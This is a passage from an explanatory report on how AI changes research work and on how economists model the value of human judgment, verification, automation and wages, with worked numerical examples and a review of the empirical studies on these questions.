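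Designing and interpreting experiments surely involves judgment, but in these tasks the results soon show whether a choice was good. It is more accurate to say that AI can judge well where it quickly learns the outcome. It is less clear how fast AI is improving at this. The leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing saved, but only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration, when measured by their final scores.

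Political science is a harder case for this explanation because study designs there can't be scored automatically. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Models can therefore do well at some work that people have to judge. Perhaps they do better at design because textbooks and past papers contain clear standards for it, and much less about which questions will prove worth asking.

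*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. The study gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models' broad directions resembled those of human researchers, but their concrete approaches were much less similar. As in TASTE, resemblance is an imperfect measure, since a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against the model. Together, the two studies make it hard to say that AI is generally good at methods and bad at questions.

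### How researchers' work is changing

People still run research programmes as a whole. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test named InnovationEval. But within those programmes, trying an idea has become much cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the chips it trains on, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day.

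Wen and colleagues describe alignment research as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with more promising directions than people to pursue them. Handing well-specified problems to agents would free researchers to work on other problems, but it also gives them more to read. Chen and colleagues required a short paper on every method so that people could understand what the agents had tried, and the agents wrote 1,601 papers. At ten minutes each, one person would need nearly seven working weeks to read them all. Mathematicians faced the same problem with OpenAI's proofs.

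Staff at AI companies believe AI has made them much faster. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents said they used Claude for 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, but most thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

Such estimates can be badly wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in early 2025 in which 16 experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The developers thought afterwards the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when using them. Today's agents are far more capable, so neither figure describes work in late 2026. The experiment is still a good reason to time people's work instead of asking them how fast it went.

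The large speed-ups that researchers have measured are mostly for single tasks. Anthropic's best model made training code run 52 times faster, but that doesn't make its researchers 52 times faster. If experiments take 60% of a researcher's week and agents make them ten times faster, the other 40% still takes as long as before. The same work then needs 46% of the week, so the researcher is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time, the researcher would be only 2.5 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from choosing problems and judging results faster, or from letting agents do that too.

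## How economists model the value of human judgment and checking

When experiments become nearly free, people still have to choose the problems and judge the results. In most economic models of this work, it becomes more valuable for as long as only people can do it. Economists disagree about how long that will be and which part of the work will be scarce.

### Predicting what will happen and deciding what it is worth

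Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat recent AI as cheap prediction, where prediction means using available information to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgment, which they define as putting a value on each outcome. An old rule combines the two: the decision-maker multiplies each action's payoff in every possible situation by the probability of that situation, adds the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. In symbols, the chosen action x maximizes Σ p(θ) × u(x, θ), where θ is the situation, prediction supplies the probabilities p, and judgment supplies the payoffs u. In this model, people need time to find out their payoffs, whereas economists usually assume they already know them.

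Suppose the bus planner's town can keep its evening service, which is worth 70 points whatever happens, or replace it with a new route. There is a 60% chance that a college will open a campus on the edge of town. Until the council thinks it through, the new route is equally likely to be worth 100 points or nothing if the campus opens, and the same is true if it doesn't.

An AI that predicts perfectly whether the campus will open is no use by itself, because the new route would still be worth 50 points on average in either case and the council would keep the old service, which is worth 70. If the council could work out the payoffs instantly but had no prediction, it should switch only if the new route was worth 100 in both cases, which has a 25% chance. A route that is good only if the campus opens is worth 60 on average, which is still less than 70. The town would then average 77.5 points.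 With both the prediction and the payoffs, the council would switch half the time and the town would average 85. The prediction therefore adds 7.5 points when the council also has the judgment to work out the payoffs.

Thinking delays the decision, and in the model delay reduces the payoff. The table shows how much the prediction is worth if the town keeps 80%, 90%, 94% or all of the eventual payoff after taking the time to work out the new route's value in one situation.

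| Payoff left after judging one situation | Best average without the prediction | Best average with it | Value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 70.0 | 76.5 | 6.5 |
| 94% | 70.5 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 77.5 | 85.0 | 7.5 |

If judgment is too slow, the council keeps the old service without thinking about it, and the prediction is worthless. As judgment gets quicker, the prediction becomes more valuable, because the council can concentrate on the one situation that will occur. But once judgment is very quick, the council can consider both situations without a prediction, so having one saves it less. Likewise, better prediction makes improving judgment more worthwhile when judgment is moderately quick, and less worthwhile when it is very quick. The abstract describes the two as complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult, but doesn't mention that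 they stop being complements when judgment is very quick.

In a companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) find that better prediction raises the return to some types of judgment and lowers it for others. They also find that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

### Writing a judgment down in advance

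Some judgments need to be made only once. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the example of a bank that can't be sure whether a card payment is fraudulent. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the bank $10 in goodwill, and approving a fraud costs it $490. At a 2% chance of fraud, the expected loss is $9.80 either way, so the bank should refuse payments above 2% and approve those below. Somebody has to decide on the $10 and $490 figures, but software can then apply them to millions of payments. A single rule wouldn't suit the patients considering a biopsy, because their payoffs differ.

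Agrawal and colleagues use this idea to suggest which decisions people will keep. In the most common situations, people know from experience what to do and can write a program to do it. In the rarest, nobody can tell which situation has arisen, so the best available response is a default, which a program can also carry out. People keep the decisions in between, where an AI can recognise the situation but nobody has written down the right response. This contradicts the common belief that people will keep the most complex work.

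Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a month, of which 700 follow known rules, 200 need judgment and 100 get a default response. If a better AI can recognise 50 of those last 100, people have 250 cases to judge instead of 200. If the office then studies their decisions and writes rules for 150 of those cases, people have only 100 left to judge. Better AI can therefore first raise the demand for judgment and then make it possible to automate it.

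The 2018 model assumes that only people can judge, because no AI at the time could work out payoffs that exist in people's heads. That assumption is much weaker now because a language model can ask the council about its priorities and compare the answers with its past decisions, although the priorities would still be the council's own.

### Where the hours go

The work that AI doesn't speed up, whether or not it counts as judgment, limits how quickly a whole project can be finished, just as it limits how much a researcher can do in a week. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI first speeds up finding the answer and then also speeds up checking it.

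| Part of the project | Hours without AI | AI finds the answer | AI also checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Finding an answer | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking it | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Explaining it | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 32 |
| Speed-up | | 2.4 times | 3.1 times |

When AI finds an answer 60 times faster, the whole project goes only 2.4 times faster. Once AI also checks the answer, explaining it takes more than 60% of the time, up from a fifth. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which computers checked in about a day, is an extreme case.

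The table covers a case in which the AI produces one answer and that answer is worth checking. If the AI produces ten answers, at an hour each, and people spend ten hours checking each one, the project takes 140 hours, longer than it did without AI. Producing answers quickly saves time only if someone or something can tell which ones are worth checking.

### When one bad part spoils the whole

Economists call production "O-ring" production when poor quality in one task can ruin good work in the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hours spent on different tasks add up, but in these models the qualities of the tasks multiply. If each of ten tasks has a quality of 90%, the product has a quality of about 35%. Raising one task to 95% adds about 2 percentage points. If machines have made the other nine tasks perfect, the same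 improvement adds 5 points, so skill at the last human task has become more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest. Suppose a consultant has 40 hours for four tasks, and the quality of each is the number of hours spent on it divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. Ten hours on each gives four qualities of 0.5, which multiply to 0.0625. If a machine takes over two of the tasks and does them only as well as the consultant did, the consultant can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, which raises the product to 0.25, four times what it was.

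Income from work can therefore rise while machines take over part of a job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of an occupation's "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) criticises these measures for leaving out the order of the tasks, which also affects the gains from AI. If AI does two steps in a row, they might need only one human check afterwards, whereas two separate steps might need two.

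Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a related idea to the whole economy. They combine the outputs of many tasks with this formula:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so every task is a "weak link". Even if all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would only equal that of the remaining task. When σ is ½, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). This is the arithmetic of the 100-hour project, where 1/Y₁ and 1/Y₂ are the hours each part takes and Y is the number of projects completed per hour.

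The history of automation fits this picture. Better machines have raised productivity mainly by taking on more of the work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no further tasks had passed from people to machines in that time and everything else had improved as it did.

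In the simulation that continues past trends, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, and growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. These dates are speculative, because Jones and Tonetti label their numbers preliminary and measured which tasks had been automated with ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic" step.

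Choosing a question may be one of these weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is how the work is divided now, but the formula also allows for machines making those choices.

### Discovery as a ranked list

Choosing a hypothesis looks less distinctively human in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023), which models discovery as a search through an enormous set of possible designs, such as molecules that might bind to a protein. Just 30 components that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations. The scientist uses a theory, a hunch or an AI to estimate each design's probability of success, then tests the designs in order, starting with the most promising. The search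 ends at the first success, or when the next design's probability of success times the value of a success falls below the cost of testing it.

If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $100,000, a test is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least 10%. The table compares a list based on a chemist's intuition with one based on an AI's predictions.

| | Chemist's list | AI's list |
|---|---|---|
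| Chances of success, in order | 20%, 20%, 15%, 12%, then below 10% | 50%, 20%, then below 10% |
| Most tests worth doing | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of finding a success | 52% | 60% |
| Average number of tests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Average profit | $223,000 | $450,000 |

The AI's list gives a better chance of success with half the testing. In other cases, a better model makes more candidates worth testing, so total spending on tests goes up.

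Once the predictions are good, testing is the slowest part of the search. A laboratory can run its tests one at a time and stop at the first success, or run them all at once to save time. For the chemist's list, testing all four at once always costs $400,000, while testing one at a time costs about $298,000 on average. Faster tests favour testing one at a time, because the wait for each result is shorter. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a field could get stuck running slow tests in parallel if nobody invests in faster ones. They see "self-driving" laboratories, where robots run the tests and the AI learns from each result, as a possible solution.

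This model is less reassuring for scientists than the first one. It counts picking a promising hypothesis as prediction, so the chemists who select candidates are at risk along with the technicians who test them. Agrawal and colleagues expect more demand for people who understand both AI and a scientific field. People also still define success, as physicists did for the gravitational-wave detectors. In a later paper, *AI in Science*, the same three economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, give people a larger role. They treat human judgment as indispensable for tasks such as thinking up explanations and weighing trade-offs, especially where data are sparse. They assume this at the start of their analysis, so the paper isn't evidence for it.

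### Checking as the scarce resource

The search model assumes that a successful test can be trusted. Much of what AI agents produce has no such test, and in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's capacity to check it will limit the whole economy. They are partly replying to *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, in which, as they read it, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) expect flexible human judgment to become more valuable as AI improves. Catalini and colleagues think AI agents will learn much of that judgment. But even a manager who recognises good work at a glance can't look at everything a hundred agents produce.

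Their model gives each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the outcome to become clear, divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a software error to years for a bad investment. Experience shortens the wait because a veteran can often tell early how something will turn out. However, an expert who judges twice as fast but earns three times as much costs 50% more per check.

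Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work. The names in the table come from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are illustrations.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone": a short program with clear tests | "Runaway risk zone": a ten-year investment plan |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan zone": repairing an old roof | "Pure tacit zone": calming a feud within a family firm |

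The second cell is the dangerous one, because a company saves money by using agents there, while other people may bear much of the harm if the work is bad. Catalini and colleagues expect this cell to grow because automation is getting cheaper faster than checking is. They predict good pay for people who can check such work or will accept liability for it.

One AI can check another's work, but it will catch fewer errors if the two share the same blind spots. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its reports. A checker whose blind spots are independent of the agent's might miss 10% of those errors, leaving 1% of the reports wrong. A checker built on the same model might miss 80% of them, leaving 8% wrong. A company that assumed an error rate of 1% when it was really 8% would trust its reports far too much. Several independently written programs checked the Riemann proof, which greatly reduced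 the risk of shared blind spots.

That proof also shows a limit of the theory. Lean made it easy to check an argument that no person could have read, so the cost of checking doesn't always depend on human time. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by reclassifying any check that a machine can perform as ordinary work to automate. The work left for people is then, by definition, whatever nobody has learned to measure. This work will always be scarce in their model, but the model can't show how much of it there will be. They also don't estimate the two costs from data, so their prediction of a widening gap depends on how they assume the costs will change.

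Their argument about training is easier to test. In the model, new experience depends on study and practice multiplied together, each raised to a power:

New experience = constant × study^γ × practice^(1−γ)

If γ is ½, cutting practice to a quarter halves the new experience a beginner gains. With no practice, the beginner gains none, however much they study. Meanwhile, existing experience fades or goes out of date. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Simulated practice can make up for the lost practice to the extent that it resembles real work.

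Experts face a related problem, the "Codifier's Curse". Every time they correct an AI, they create an example that can help train it to work without them. Refusing to help wouldn't protect them for long, since a company can usually find another expert who will.

### If machines can do every essential task

In the weak-link models, people do well because they hold the last links. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens once machines can do those too. He makes two main assumptions:

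- For every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of computing power can replace a person. He calls this artificial general intelligence. It includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and social work, where extra computing makes up for the missing human touch.
- The total amount of computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth or becoming exorbitantly expensive. He suggests that bottlenecks may include energy, logistics, science and decision-making, and that supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

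He proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. The number of people in the model is fixed, so if only people did some essential task, its output would stay the same while everything else grew. The task would become ever more valuable, until it was worth spending computing power on it, however much it took. Comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive country gains by specialising in what it does relatively well, therefore wouldn't keep any of this work for people alone.

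From then on, people and computers add to output separately. If all work is bottleneck work, output is Y = A × (Q + H), where Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing grows. Suppose 100 people each do work that would otherwise take one unit of computing, and each unit produces $50,000 a year. Each person earns $50,000. When the economy has 100 units of computing, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10%, and with 99,900 they receive 0.1%, although their wages haven't changed. People may keep doing supplementary work, but their pay can't rise above the cost of the computing that would replace them.

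Workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before such machines existed. If they didn't, some of them could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to. This argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that the rest of the economy has made expensive. It also applies only to workers' total earnings, so some people can lose a great deal. Their wages adjust gradually if the pace of automation depends on growth in computing power, but if it depends on new AI methods, wages can drop suddenly when a machine learns the last task that had kept a skill scarce.

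Restrepo extends the model to science, where AI research makes every unit of computing more productive. If ideas get harder to find at a rate he calls β, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power. With β equal to 1 and computing power growing by 10% a year, output grows by about 20% a year. Labour's share of income would shrink, but his equations imply that wages would rise by about 10% a year, because the computing each worker saves becomes more valuable.

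His first assumption matters most. It is plausible for much judgment and checking, given how quickly machines have learned parts of both. It is less plausible where people specifically want a human. No amount of computing can turn a chess engine into a human champion or replace the voters in an election. If people spent a steady share of their growing incomes on things that only humans can provide, labour's share of income wouldn't fall to zero. Restrepo replies that few parents would refuse their sick child a far better doctor because it lacked the human touch. That is convincing for medicine, but it doesn't apply to roles that only a human can fill, such as human chess champion.

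The model also separates deciding what is worthwhile from being paid to decide it. Restrepo's machines produce whatever people value, so somebody's preferences still guide the economy. A patient who decides how much to fear a missed cancer is exercising judgment in the economists' sense, but isn't paid for it. People could keep setting goals as customers, voters and owners even if wages made up only a tiny share of the economy's income.

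### A celebrated study that nobody should rely on

These models make different predictions about experts' work and pay. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper that appeared to test them almost perfectly. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large company that gave its materials scientists an AI tool in random order. The scientists supposedly spent less time inventing materials and more time evaluating the AI's suggestions, and those with the best judgment gained by far the most. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two leading economists at MIT, praised the paper, and newspapers reported it widely.

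In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. Acemoglu and Autor said the same. Articles about AI and science still cite the paper's figures, but those figures are not valid evidence. Scientists with good judgment may benefit more from AI, but that claim needs other evidence.

### Hiring, pay and how beginners learn

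Sounder studies have measured jobs and pay, though not judgment itself. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from a large American payroll company and found that, since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

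Catalini and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their Missing Junior Loop, and it does suggest that experience has protected people so far. But software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. These pressures may have affected beginners most, because companies short of money often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole company equally, but not for pressures that fall mainly on beginners.

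Danish records show much less change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and teaching, to official data on their earnings and hours. Users of AI chatbots said they saved about 3% of their working time on average, and the chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The data stop in 2024, before capable agents were common, so they provide little evidence about the technology of late 2026.

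Neither study separates people who choose goals or check results from people who produce answers, so neither can show that judgment is now better paid. Evidence from individual professions can't show this either, because other factors were also at work. American radiologists' pay rose while demand for scans was already growing, and the US Weather Service lost forecasters to budget cuts.

There is better evidence on how beginners learn, which depends on how they use the machine. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and beginners gained the most. When the AI went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from it.

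In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the programming work significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain ideas did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

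The support agents had to read each suggestion and deal with a real customer, so they kept practising while the AI helped. But many of the programmers gave the AI the work they would have learned from. This difference matches the role of practice in Catalini and colleagues' equation, although neither study followed people long enough to show whether beginners became good judges of other people's work.

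A company can preserve that practice by having beginners attempt a task before they see the AI's answer, or by giving them old cases with known results. Both take longer than using the AI alone. Employees who learn good judgment this way can also leave for a competitor, so each company has a reason to let others do the training. A shortage of experienced people would then appear only years later, when today's experts retire.
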